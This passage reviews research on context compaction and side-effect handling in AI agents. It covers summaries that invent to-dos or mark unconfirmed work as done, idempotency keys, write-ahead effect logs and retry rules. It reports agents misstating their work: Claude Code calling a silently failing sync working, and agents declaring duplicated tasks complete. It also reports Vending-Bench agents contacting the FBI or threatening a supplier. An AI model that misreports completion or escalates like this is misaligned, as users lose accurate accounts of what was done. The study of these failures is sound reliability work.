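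In the to-do, "the movie list" contains a hidden inference that Leslie wanted the whole note. The summariser dropped the condition from the request, leaving a simple instruction. The to-do looks harmless because the rest of it is right. Leslie is the correct person, the agent did have a list, and the user did want a reply.

The original request was still in the context, because OpenClaw keeps the first user message word for word. The agent could have compared the to-do with the user's wording and noticed the difference, but it followed the to-do, which was more specific and which it could carry out at once. So keeping the user's instruction in the context is not enough to prevent this kind of error. In a long chat with many requests, the summariser may also have replaced the original message, leaving the agent nothing to compare the to-do with.

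The invented deliverables involved a similar misreading. One task was to refund a payment. The summariser added the to-do "Verify and report the resulting transaction", so the agent submitted 8217 as its answer, when the task expected none. In a contradicted-state case, the agent had to total the money sent to some roommates. The summary listed "Jennifer Powell: $531.00", which didn't match the transactions the app had returned, and the agent included the wrong amount.

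In 20 of the 29 runs, the summary was wrong about what the user wanted, while only 3 runs involved a false statement about the environment. These proportions might differ in tasks where payments time out or tools crash.

### What the tracing can establish

The tracing shows that agents act on bad entries, but it is weaker evidence that the entries caused the failures, because Min and Chen don't report how often *successful* actions carry out a summary entry. An agent that works from a to-do list probably takes most of its actions from the list, whether the list is right or wrong. If 80% of successful actions also followed an entry, tracing 29 of 35 failures to one would mean much less.

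Some of the runs might have failed even without compaction. On AppWorld's separate test tasks, the same agent failed about 16% of the time with its full history. An agent with the full history can also misread "as per their request".

One test task comes closer to showing that a summary entry caused an error. The user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have set meditation to "no". In all three runs, the summariser recorded a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the line and failed in two of them, but succeeded in the third. When Min and Chen's filter removed the entry, the agent succeeded in all three runs. This suggests that the entry made the error more likely but didn't guarantee it, though three runs with the filter and three without are very few.

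The 35 failures are also not all independent. AppWorld generates several variants of a task from one template, and a single template accounts for 9 of the failures, all of them rewritten constraints with no support. Without that template, 20 of the remaining 26 failures follow an entry, but the number of rewritten constraints drops from 15 to 6. When Min and Chen counted each failure pattern once per template, 15 of 19 cases followed an entry. The general finding is therefore better supported than the ranking of the patterns.

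The annotators were language models, and they knew that each run had failed. They could also see the evaluation script and other runs of the same task, so they may have found it easy to pick out an entry to blame. A second, independent round of annotation agreed with the first in all 44 failed runs about whether the failing action followed an entry, and in 40 of them about whether the entry had support. A script also checked the quoted entries and actions against the logs. These checks make careless mistakes less likely, but both rounds could still have the same bias.

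In the annotated sample, 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported ones, so the lack of a source doesn't mean that an entry is probably false. "Correct" here means that following the entry would not violate any of the task's evaluation checks. In the failure tracing, by contrast, the great majority of harmful entries lacked support. The sample contained only 24 incorrect entries, so it could easily miss a real difference. The two analyses also tested support differently, because the failure tracing counted only environment outputs and not the previous summary. The evidence so far doesn't show that checking for a source is a good way to find wrong entries.

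### The effect of very small windows

Min and Chen set their compaction threshold at 4,096 tokens and kept only the first prompt and the most recent interaction word for word. According to OpenClaw's documentation, compaction with a million-token window normally starts at 750,000 tokens, about 180 times Min and Chen's threshold.

Two earlier papers by Min, Chen and colleagues suggest that such a small window makes failures more common. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents passed fewer AppWorld tasks as their context shrank, even though they could retrieve lost information from the apps, and that the effect was worse on longer tasks. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that small windows affected how consistently an agent solved a task more than whether it could solve it. Most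 compactions added only a little work, and a few caused most of the serious damage. An agent with an ordinary window compacts its context less often, so it should encounter harmful summaries less often.

The effect of a larger window on the share of unsupported entries is harder to predict. In Min and Chen's runs, the share was highest in the first summary, and many ordinary sessions probably never need a second. But an agent that compacts after 4,096 tokens has done little work, so its first summary has few results to report and plenty of work still to plan. After 750,000 tokens, the summariser would have far more tool output to draw on, but would also have to leave out much more of it.

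## Repeated actions and false completion

An agent that continues from a summary may repeat finished work if the summary omits it. If the summary presents a guess as fact, or a plan or an attempt as completed, the agent may stop too early or base its next steps on something that never happened.

If the invoice agent emails a reminder about invoice 1042 and the summariser leaves out the effect record, the agent may send a second one, because the ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid and doesn't show that a reminder was sent. If the email tool instead times out and the summariser writes "reminder sent", the agent moves on, and a week later it phones the client about a reminder that may never have arrived.

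An agent is less likely to catch a false completion than a repeated action. A repeated step often leaves a sign, such as an identical output or an error message about a file that already exists, while a skipped step produces no output.

### When a repeat does harm

Some repeats waste only time and tokens, while others change the world a second time.

| Repeated action | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|
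| Listing the open invoices again | No change outside the agent, and perhaps fresher information |
| Setting an invoice's status to "reminded" again | No change, because the status is already set |
| Emailing the client again | A second email |
| Paying a supplier again | A second payment, which the firm has to recover |

Programmers call an action *idempotent* if doing it twice leaves the same result as doing it once. Reading a ledger or setting a status is idempotent, but sending an email or making a payment usually isn't. When an agent's summary may be wrong, the agent should often reread the source, so many repeated actions aren't necessarily a bad sign. But if the agent has a limited number of steps, even harmless repeats can use them up and make the task fail.

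### Carrying on when the work is done

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, by Min, Wu and colleagues, measured how a summary changes an agent's next actions. They used the model MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summariser on 147 AppWorld tasks. They compared summaries from a compaction method adapted from OpenClaw with truncation, which drops the oldest turns and keeps the newest ones word for word.

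Although truncation loses all the early work, it did as well as summarising or slightly better with budgets of roughly 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarising did clearly better only at the tightest budget, which was smaller still, with a success rate of 72.8% against 42.2% for truncation. AppWorld suits truncation because an agent can look up most of the lost information in the apps again.

On 168 separate test tasks, with a budget of 4,096 tokens, the comparison depended on the model and the difficulty of the task.

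| Model and tasks | Full history | Truncation | OpenClaw summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, easy | 95.6% | 92.1% | 87.7% |
| MiniMax-M3, medium | 87.5% | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M3, hard | 75.4% | 33.3% | 60.3% |
| MiniMax-M3, all | 85.7% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, all | 82.7% | 58.3% | 46.1% |

Summaries helped MiniMax-M3 only on the hard tasks, presumably because those depend more on early work, while truncation did better overall with Kimi-K2.7-Code. So neither method is reliably safer. Still, truncation did surprisingly well, which suggests that the newest turns contain something that summaries tend to lose.

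Min, Wu and colleagues then tested whether the agent could recognise the end of a task. They went back to the last decision in runs that included at least one compaction. They gave the agent either its actual summary context, a truncated history of the same size or the full history, and sampled ten next actions under each condition. The results below are for a budget of about 2,000 tokens.

| Context | Agent ended the task | Agent ended it in the required form |
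|---|---|---|
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| Truncated history | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |

Summaries also did worst at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The gap was widest on tasks that needed no answer, where the agent only had to declare the task complete. With a summary, the agent more often took further actions or gave an answer the task didn't call for.

The prompt may contribute to this. OpenClaw's template always includes a "Next Steps" heading, and by the end of the task the agent may have completed every step listed there. The newer turns record the completed actions, but the old list remains in the context and still looks like work to do. Min, Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

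The test measures whether agents fail to stop when a task is finished, but not whether they stop too early. Every decision in it comes from the end of a run, so an agent that stopped at every opportunity would score 100%. Agents with truncated histories scored higher than agents with full ones. Recent turns may make the end easier to recognise, or agents may stop more readily when they have less to read. An agent that doesn't stop at once can still complete its task. At the tightest budget, agents with summaries completed far more tasks than agents with truncated histories.

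### Blocked and repeated actions after compaction

A better test of compaction is to continue the agent's run from the same point with and without it. Min, Wu and colleagues restored the apps to their exact state at 590 compaction points and ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. In half the conditions the agent had the previous summary and the new turns in full, and in the other half it had the updated summary and only the latest turn in full. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the most recent compaction from any damage done by earlier ones.

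An action counted as *blocked* if AppWorld returned an error, and as *repeated* if it exactly matched a call the agent had already made. Compaction raised the rate of blocked actions by 0.108 at the first step, or about 11 extra errors per 100 continuations. It raised the rate of repeated actions by 0.031 at the first step and by more at the second. Both effects stayed above zero for all five steps.

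A detail that the summariser got wrong can block an action. In some cases, the summary contained an incorrect variable name, and the agent's code failed when it used that name. The agent then has to find the correct detail, which may explain why the extra repeats build up a step later than the extra errors.

The repeat count treats harmless and harmful repeats alike, so looking up a contact again counts the same as paying a friend again. The count also requires an exact match, so a second reminder with slightly different wording would not count. Min, Wu and colleagues later used these counts to improve the summariser's prompt, but they warn that their measure may miss *silent state corruption*, where the agent's record is wrong but no error appears. A false "reminder sent" in the record would usually be an example of this.

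### Why the facts can survive while the agent loses its place

In a full history, the order of events shows how far the work has progressed. A summary loses that order, so even if every statement in it is true, it may no longer be clear where the agent is in the task.

Suppose the invoice agent has 12 overdue accounts and has emailed seven of the clients. A summary might list all 12 clients with their correct balances, state that reminders are under way, and give "continue sending reminders" as the next step. The summary is accurate, but the agent can't tell from it which client to email next. It needs a list of all seven clients it has emailed, because it can't distinguish a client left off the list from one it hasn't contacted.

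The summariser can copy an account balance from a tool output, but it often has to infer what remains to be done. It must also correct the old summary, since an entry under "In Progress" becomes wrong when the agent finishes the work.

Another experiment in the same study measured how much influence recent events keep after a summariser absorbs them. At each decision, Min, Wu and colleagues sampled 24 next actions under several versions of the context and compared them with the actions under the full history. Their measure was based on total variation:

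TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the agent takes action a under two different contexts. The result is 0 if the agent behaves identically under both and 1 if it never chooses the same action. After a correction for sampling noise, the averages were:

| How the context held the new turns | Distance from full-history behaviour |
|---|---|
| Old summary plus the new turns in full | 0.149 |
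| Updated summary that absorbs the new turns | 0.233 |
| Old summary with the new turns left out | 0.289 |

Keeping the new turns in full reduced the distance by 0.140 compared with leaving them out, while summarising them reduced it by 0.056. By this measure, the summary kept about 40% of the turns' influence. Min, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether the summariser omitted something, recorded the progress wrongly, or recorded it correctly in a form the agent failed to use.

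A warning against repeats doesn't seem to be enough. The Hermes prompt calls for a numbered list of completed actions with their outcomes, written as dated facts in the past tense. The text placed before each summary also includes a warning against repeating earlier work. Yet on the 168 test tasks, agents with the Hermes prompt did worse than agents with OpenClaw's, at 65.2% against 71.4% with MiniMax-M3 and 37.8% against 46.1% with Kimi-K2.7-Code.

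One line in that text may push the agent towards the opposite error of stopping early. The line is an instruction not to fulfil requests mentioned in the summary because "they were already addressed". That makes sense in a chat, where a new user message usually follows, but it is false in the middle of a single long task, when the request is still open. The success rates don't show whether the line caused any early stopping, but they do show that explicit wording about completed actions doesn't guarantee better results.

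### Twelve summarisers on the same tasks

AppWorld tests one kind of work. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve summarising models on 200 tasks of three kinds: 79 web searches from BrowseComp, 96 software repairs from SWE-bench and 25 office tasks from an internal collection. It included only tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs with its full history.

For each task, Chen and colleagues took one successful run and stopped it 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. A summariser reduced the history to about 10% of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with the files and tools as they were when the run stopped. Claude Opus 4.8 was the agent for search and coding, and GPT-5.5 Codex was the agent for office work. They ran three continuations from each summary so that one unlucky run wouldn't decide the result.

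The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5. The agent, tasks and summary length were the same throughout, so the 22.5-point gap is good evidence that summary quality matters.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol annotate the agent's behaviour in the failed continuations. The annotator did not see the summary. The shares below overlap because one run can show several behaviours.

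| Behaviour | Share of failed continuations |
|---|---|
| Trying to recover earlier information | 95.1% |
| Redundant searches or tool calls | 76.3% |
| Repeating completed work | 54.8% |
| Acting on an open hypothesis as if it were established | 45.9% |
| Reopening a settled question | 30.1% |
| Departing from a constraint or target | 27.8% |
| Skipping unfinished work or claiming it was complete | 9.8% |

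Repeated work was over five times as common as skipped work, the category closest to false completion. Among failed runs, the rate of repeated work was 18.2 percentage points higher when the summary omitted an important fact, and 13.8 points higher when the summary was wrong about the state of the work. Acting on an unconfirmed hypothesis was 10.5 points more common when the summary distorted a goal or constraint.

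These comparisons leave out successful runs, so they don't show how often an agent repeats work and still finishes. Chen and colleagues checked a subset of the annotations by hand but don't report an agreement rate.

They also classified failed runs by how the runs ended. The agent used up all its permitted actions in 91.6% of failed searches, 92.0% of failed coding tasks and 97.7% of failed office tasks. The rest were early failures, including cases where the agent submitted a wrong answer before running out of actions. The summary had turned an open hypothesis into a settled conclusion in 56.7% of early failures and 46.0% of failed runs that used up their actions. The percentages for early failures are consistent with a group of only 67 cases, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

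Early failures are probably rare partly because the agent had few actions left. When compaction came at the 25% point, early failures made up 20.8% of search failures, compared with at most 4% at later points. In one search with 140 actions remaining, eleven of the twelve summaries led mainly to early failure, usually after 29 to 70 actions. An agent that runs out of steps while repeating a search can't submit a wrong answer, so these shares don't show how the two errors would compare in ordinary use.

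### A guess that became an answer

Two of the searches show that a few words about status can change what the agent does. In one, the agent had to name a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before compaction, it found Emmanuel College in Australia, which was formed by such a merger in 1991, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. In the original run, the agent did not accept this candidate, and after 31 more actions it found the right school in South Africa.

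GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the summarisers, put Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified". The agent checked briefly and submitted the wrong girls' school after two actions. Other summarisers noted the problem with the name, and their agents searched longer, but most still settled on another school that didn't fit all the clues. The confident heading made the agent stop sooner, but removing it would not necessarily have led to the right answer.

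The other search was for a medical article with seven authors that reported 63 people excluded from a trial. Before compaction, the agent found an article with the right number of exclusions but eight authors, and decided to look elsewhere. All twelve summaries included the mismatch in author count. Three also recorded that the agent had ruled the article out, and a fourth listed the mismatch without suggesting another check. With each of these four summaries, the agent found the correct answer, in two cases within six actions.

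The remaining eight summaries left the article open as a candidate. With three of them, the agent reached the correct answer after 22 to 36 actions, and with the other five it used all 39 permitted actions. A check for missing facts would have scored all twelve summaries the same, because they all kept the observation, even though most left out the agent's decision about what it meant.

### Why coding behaves unlike search

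Compacting the history later made search tasks harder and coding tasks easier, although the summariser had more to condense in both. Chen and colleagues explained the difference by having the agent continue without any history or summary.

| Task and starting point | Compaction at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
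| Coding, original files, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, files as edited so far, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, files as edited so far, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

A coding agent saves its progress in the files it edits, and it can run the tests to check the result. At the 75% point, an agent with no memory of the earlier work still finished 71.9% of the tasks from the edited files, compared with 15.6% from the original ones. A search agent changes nothing on the web, so the sites it has ruled out and the leads it has yet to follow are recorded only in its context.

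A coding agent that hasn't edited anything yet can have the same trouble as a search agent, because its progress isn't in the files. Average success on coding tasks was 86.9% where the agent had made an edit before compaction and 53.0% where it hadn't, though the tasks in the two groups may also differ in difficulty. In one task, the agent had found a function it needed for the repair but had not yet used it. Four of the twelve summaries omitted the function, and every agent that received one of those failed. In the run that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent spent about half its eight remaining actions finding the function again. The other eight summaries named it, and four of those led to a successful repair.

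The invoice agent falls between these cases. It could look up payments and sent emails, but a call to the client or a decision to leave a disputed bill alone may not be recorded in any system it normally checks.

### The missing control

The average success rate after compaction was 56.7%, but some of the other 43.3% of tasks would probably have failed even without compaction, because the number of actions was limited. If the original run took T actions and compaction came after action b, the continuation could use at most T − b more. Chen and colleagues don't report how often an agent with the full history succeeds under that same limit. The three screening runs don't show this either, because they were complete attempts from the start.

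The limit is the length of one successful run. If an agent with its full history repeated the rest of the task several times, some attempts would take longer than the original by chance, and each of those would count as a failure. Successful continuations typically used 86% of their allowance in coding, 93% in office work and 55% in search, so there was little room for a detour in coding or office work.

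The coding results without history give some idea of how much the limit on actions matters. At the 25% point, an agent that started from scratch with the original files had about three quarters of the original run's actions available. It succeeded 48.5% of the time on tasks it had solved in all three screening attempts. This agent had no summary to mislead it, so the shortage of actions must have caused many of its failures.

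Chen and colleagues argue that the limit alone doesn't explain the difference between search and coding. Among searches stopped at the same stage, a larger allowance had no statistically significant link with success. This is a fair reason to doubt that explanation, but it doesn't show how many full-history agents would have finished in time. Their ranking of summarisers is better supported, since every summariser faced the same limit.

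The coding histories were also very short, averaging 2,300 to 5,500 tokens before compaction. Few developers would compact so early, and a summary at 10% of that length is only a few hundred tokens long.

### Results from a killed process

The failures described so far come from benchmarks. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case that a single author observed during ordinary work with Claude Code on 11 July 2026. The author was running a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service and was supposed to save the answers in a file.

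According to the author, events went as follows:

1. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal.
2. The system stopped the script for taking too long, before it could write the results to the file. The script ended with exit code 143, which means that it received a termination signal.
3. Claude Code compacted the session. The summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with specific values from the answers.
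4. A new session, on a different version of the model, continued from the summary and treated both results as confirmed.
5. The author mentioned the results in a separate chat with Claude, which also accepted them.
6. The author opened the output file and found no successful results, only 11 failed queries.

By this account, the summariser didn't invent the values, because they had appeared in the terminal, but it failed to distinguish between two side effects. The service had answered A1, but the script had not saved the answer, so "completed" was true only of the query. A better summary would have recorded the terminal output and exit code as observations and marked the file write as unconfirmed until the agent had checked it. An action log that kept the exit code with the output would have preserved the evidence for this distinction.

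The author reports that A1 and A2 succeeded, but also that all 11 attempts in the file had failed with an error from the service. If the script died before it wrote the file, the 11 failures may have come from another run, but the author doesn't explain this. It is unclear whether the two results were real and then lost or whether something else went wrong.

The author describes three related mistakes from the same two days. Claude Code reported that a database synchronisation was working when it had been failing silently for 20 days, treated a lookup function as applied when it had never run, and presented an outdated file listing as current. These mistakes are consistent with a habit of trusting whatever is in the context, but the author doesn't trace them to a summary. The paper includes steps for reproducing the killed-process case but no results from repeated trials. It shows convincingly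 how a summary could record an attempted action as completed, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Ordered goods treated as delivered

An agent can also make this mistake without any summary. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language-model agents a simulated vending machine business to run. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered goods by email and told a helper agent when to restock the machine. Deliveries took a few days, and the agent received an email when each one arrived.

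In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived when they were still on the way. It told the helper to stock the machine and received errors because there was nothing to stock. It treated the errors as a system failure rather than a sign that the goods were late, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that it was closing the business.

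The agent treated its announcement that the business was closed as an actual closure, but the simulation had no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued. Puzzled by the charge, the agent tried to contact the FBI. It had made the same kind of mistake earlier, when it treated an order as a delivery. Both times, it used a new inference to explain away contrary evidence from the environment. The Decoder describes a run in which another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrongly assumed that a supplier had defrauded it and sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats.

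In the most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite error, ordering new goods when the machine ran low before using what it had in storage. Stock piled up, but the business still did well. Other runs failed because the agent forgot about its orders.

Compaction can't explain these runs, because the agents received the last 30,000 tokens of their history word for word, along with tools for keeping notes. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear connection between the failures and the point at which the context filled up. Notes didn't always help either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself long daily reports on sales and stock but never reread them. So a more accurate summary would prevent only some false completions. An agent also has to wait for evidence that an action has succeeded and use the record it keeps.

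The results are from early 2025, and the models tested are now old. Andon Labs, the company behind the original benchmark, has since released a harder second version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, also mentions an Arena version in which several agents compete.

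Delayed deliveries should be a good test of whether an agent can distinguish placing an order from receiving the goods. But the headline score in Epoch AI's account is an average over five runs, and *AutoVend* points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent could lose money because it tried to restock from a delivery that hadn't arrived, or because it overpaid for stock. The scores therefore don't show how often current models still mistake ordered goods for delivered ones.

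## Recording side effects through timeouts, crashes and retries

The invoice agent calls the email tool to send a reminder, and the call times out. The mail server may never have received the request, may have sent the email and failed to report back, or may still have the request in a queue. The agent gets the same timeout in each case. If its effect record allows only "done" and "not done", the agent has to guess which one to record.

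*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) separates whether an effect occurred from the program's observation of it, which can be confirmed, failed or unknown.

### Six statuses and the evidence for them

An effect record also needs statuses for the time before the request and for effects that the agent later reverses.

| Status | Meaning | Evidence that permits it |
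|---|---|---|
| Planned | The agent intends the action, and the program has not sent it | The agent's decision |
| Issued | The program has sent the request or was about to | The program's own log entry, saved just before sending |
| Confirmed | The change exists | A reply that the receiver gives only after making the change, or a later observation of the change |
| Failed | The request had no effect and can't have one later | A definite refusal, or the receiver's report that the attempt ended without effect |
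| Unknown | The program may have sent the request and can't establish the outcome | A timeout, an ambiguous error or a restart |
| Compensated | A second action has reversed the effect or made up for it | A confirmed effect record for the second action |

"Failed" is the easiest status to assign too early. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, distinguishes "no dispatch" from "no effect". The program can confirm from its own log that it never sent a request, but once it has sent one, only the receiver can confirm that nothing happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an HTTP error alone doesn't prove that a request had no effect. A refusal because the address is invalid usually means that nothing happened, but a general server error can arrive after a payment has gone through.

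An agent should keep an action's outcome recorded as unknown until new evidence arrives. Trofimov and Novikov list three errors that come from acting without that evidence. If the agent reissues a payment that went through, it pays twice. If it carries on as though the payment succeeded, the supplier may get nothing. If it requests a refund, the payment may never have happened.

### Acknowledgements and checks

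An *acknowledgement* is the receiver's reply to a request, such as "message accepted". A *postcondition check* examines the environment afterwards to see whether the intended change exists. The two can disagree if the reply is lost after an action succeeds, or if a server reports success after completing only part of the action.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that runs such a check after every ambiguous reply and resends the request only if the change is absent. The check can return true, false or unknown, because many systems show new entries only after a delay. In one task, where the agent records an invoice, the check requires the right invoice number and amount, since a failed write could leave a half-empty row that would pass a check for the row's existence alone.

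In 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the wrapper reduced duplicate actions, and task success was similar. But the comparison agent had instructions to follow bad practice by retrying failed calls without checking and leaving out idempotency keys, so the result doesn't show that the wrapper would improve on what a capable agent does unprompted. The other task includes sending exactly one welcome message, but its published success formula covers the customer's status and not the number of messages.

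*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs that differed only in whether the agent checked for an earlier payment before retrying. Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment, to Alex, returned a server error after it had gone through. In one run, the agent listed its payments to Alex, found the $200 and paid the other seven. In the other, it started again from Alex without checking. The second $200 to Alex emptied the account, so the last payment went on the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven requirements of the task's evaluator, which checked who received money and whether each payment was $200, but not how many payments each person got.

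### Writing before acting

Databases protect themselves against crashes with *write-ahead logging*. As *LogAct* (2026) explains, the database saves a description of each transaction to a log before it changes the stored data. An agent's program can treat side effects the same way:

1. It saves a planned record to durable storage, with the action, its arguments and an idempotency key.
2. It marks the record as issued and waits until the storage has saved the mark.
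3. It sends the request with the key.
4. It saves the reply and marks the record as confirmed or failed. If the call times out or the reply is ambiguous, it marks the record as unknown.
5. After a restart, before the agent takes any new action, it queries the receiver about every record marked issued or unknown.

If the receiver reports the effect, the program marks the record as confirmed. If the receiver reports that the attempt ended without effect, the program marks it as failed, and the agent may send the request again. If the receiver has no status query but supports idempotency keys, the program can resend the request with the original key and use the reply to determine the outcome. If it supports neither, the record stays unknown and the agent should ask a person.

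Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when a retry is justified:

retry allowed = K ∨ (for every w in W: the attempt has ended in w and had no effect in w)

If an agent has only a timeout to go on, the action may have completed or may still be in progress. The agent may therefore retry only with an idempotency key that the receiver guarantees to honour for that operation. A retry without one may do no harm, but the agent can't know that in advance.

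The log is stored outside the context, so compaction can't remove anything from it. The program can give the agent the unresolved records along with the summary, regardless of what the summary contains. For the killed script, such a log would have shown the file write as issued but unconfirmed.

*L3M* (2026), a program for running agents, stores its records before sending anything they authorise outside the process. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes another program that logs each call with side effects before starting the tool. After a crash, the model receives a stand-in result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating". A call that never started gets the same message, which leads to an unnecessary check. That program's tests also count a record as written once it has been handed to the operating system, even if it has not been forced onto the disk, so a power cut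 could still erase the record of a request that has already gone out.

### A crash at each point

The order of the steps determines what the program can work out after a crash.

| When the crash comes | Last status in the log | What has happened outside | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program saves the plan | None | Nothing | Plan again |
| After it saves the plan, before it marks it issued | Planned | Nothing | Send |
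| After it marks it issued, before the request leaves | Issued | Nothing | Send |
| After the request leaves, before the receiver acts | Issued | Nothing yet | Wait |
| After the receiver acts, before the program saves the reply | Issued | The email has gone out | Don't send again |
| After the program saves the reply | Confirmed | The email has gone out | Carry on |

Three of these crashes leave the same status, "issued", but each calls for a different response. If the receiver acts only once on requests with the same key, the program can safely resend in all three cases without telling them apart. A status query can show that an email has gone out, but unless it also reports requests in progress, it can't distinguish a request that was never sent from one still in a queue.

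Without either, the client gets two emails if the program resends a request that had already gone out, and none if it doesn't resend one that hadn't. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* makes the more general point that a program can't make up for missing duplicate detection at the receiver by saving its own requests. The log still helps because it limits the doubt to the issued records. If the program wrote its log only after receiving a reply, a crash just before the reply would leave no record of the email, and the agent would not know to check whether it had been sent.

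### Ten thousand sends

Suppose an agent tries to send 10,000 reminder emails and 2% of the attempts time out, leaving 200 unknown outcomes. Suppose also that only half of those 200 emails went out, and that every retry gets through.

| What the agent does after a timeout | Duplicates | Omissions | Extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retries | 100 | 0 | 200 sends |
| Never retries | 0 | 100 | None |
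| Queries the status, then sends if the email is missing | 0 | 0 | 200 queries and 100 sends |
| Does the same, but 10 emails are still in the queue when it checks | 10 | 0 | 200 queries and 110 sends |
| Always retries with the original key | 0 | 0 | 200 sends |

Without an idempotency key or a way to query the outcome, the agent must risk either a duplicate or an omission. Suppose a fraction p of the timed-out requests took effect, a duplicate does harm D and an omission does harm O. The average harm per timeout is then p × D if the agent retries and (1 − p) × O if it doesn't. The agent rarely knows p, but if p is one half, it should retry when an omission is worse than a duplicate. That is probably true of a polite reminder and not of a large payment.

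### Where duplicates come from in practice

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured these errors in LIMBO, a simulation of six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Nine recent models worked through twelve kinds of office task, such as billing customers and notifying the finance team. LIMBO made chosen requests go wrong, and a hidden ledger recorded every effect that took place. Li ran 25,930 episodes.

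When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But the strongest models duplicated 56% of *late commits*, where the request times out but takes effect 90 seconds later, and ended up with duplicates in 74% of *redeliveries*, where the network delivers one request twice. In a redelivery the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check.

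Li proves that checking alone can't solve the late-commit problem. The proof compares two cases in which a write without key support times out. In the first, the request never takes effect, and in the second, it takes effect after a delay δ. An agent that always finishes the task in the first case must resend within some time T. If δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the lag before new entries become visible, the agent can't distinguish the two cases before it resends. It therefore resends in the second case too, and the late request adds a duplicate.

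Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With the fixed 90-second delay, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking got the right number of effects in 99% of episodes, compared with 43% for one that waited 60 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right number in only 84%. Agents that could attach a key to any write reached 92% with no added wait. Li chose that range of delays, so the exact percentages depend on the choice.

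Li then gave every write that wasn't already safe to repeat an optional idempotency key and changed nothing else. Four models produced these duplicate rates:

| What went wrong | Original tools | Keys available on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after a successful write | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Batch only partly completed | 25% | 0% |
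| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes with a fault. Of 490 resends after late commits, 432 reused the original key, and none of these caused duplicates. This follows from how the simulated services treat keys, so the experiment measures how often agents use keys properly. In another 56 resends, the first request had no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. In the remaining two, the agent changed the key, once by adding "-retry1", and both led to duplicates.

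Li found that when the surrounding program retried automatically without the model seeing it, the share of episodes with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. In one case, with GPT-6 Sol, adding a protective layer and a notice that it would check before any repeat raised late-commit duplicates from 50% to 71%, because the model asked the human operator less often and relied on a check that couldn't detect requests in progress. Writes with no way to check had fewer duplicates than writes with a check, 13% against roughly 30%, because agents asked the operator instead. The simulated operator answered truthfully within 15 minutes, which a real firm may not manage.

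In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A summary based on such a report would repeat the claim, and only a separate effect log or the receiver's records could contradict it. Each task ended with a request to do everything exactly once, so the rates might be higher with ordinary instructions. Without that request, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check can resolve. The services were simulated, and the test of universal keys is exploratory because Li added it after registering the original study plan. The test still supports the view that the receiver's interface matters more than the model when a check can't reveal the outcome.

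### What the log adds to a key

A key prevents a second effect, but the agent can't tell from the key alone whether the first one occurred. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the two functions separately. The full system saved each action before sending it, attached a key, and queried the receiver after a crash. Xu stopped or disrupted this system at set points and compared it with versions that lacked some of these parts, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The actions were adding an alert, updating a ticket and moving a case from one state to another.

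In 200 trials with a crash after the effect or a repeated request, the full system never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. A version with the log and key but without the query after a crash also never repeated an effect. However, in the 100 trials where the program crashed after the effect but before recording that it was complete, that version could never establish what had happened, while the full system always could.

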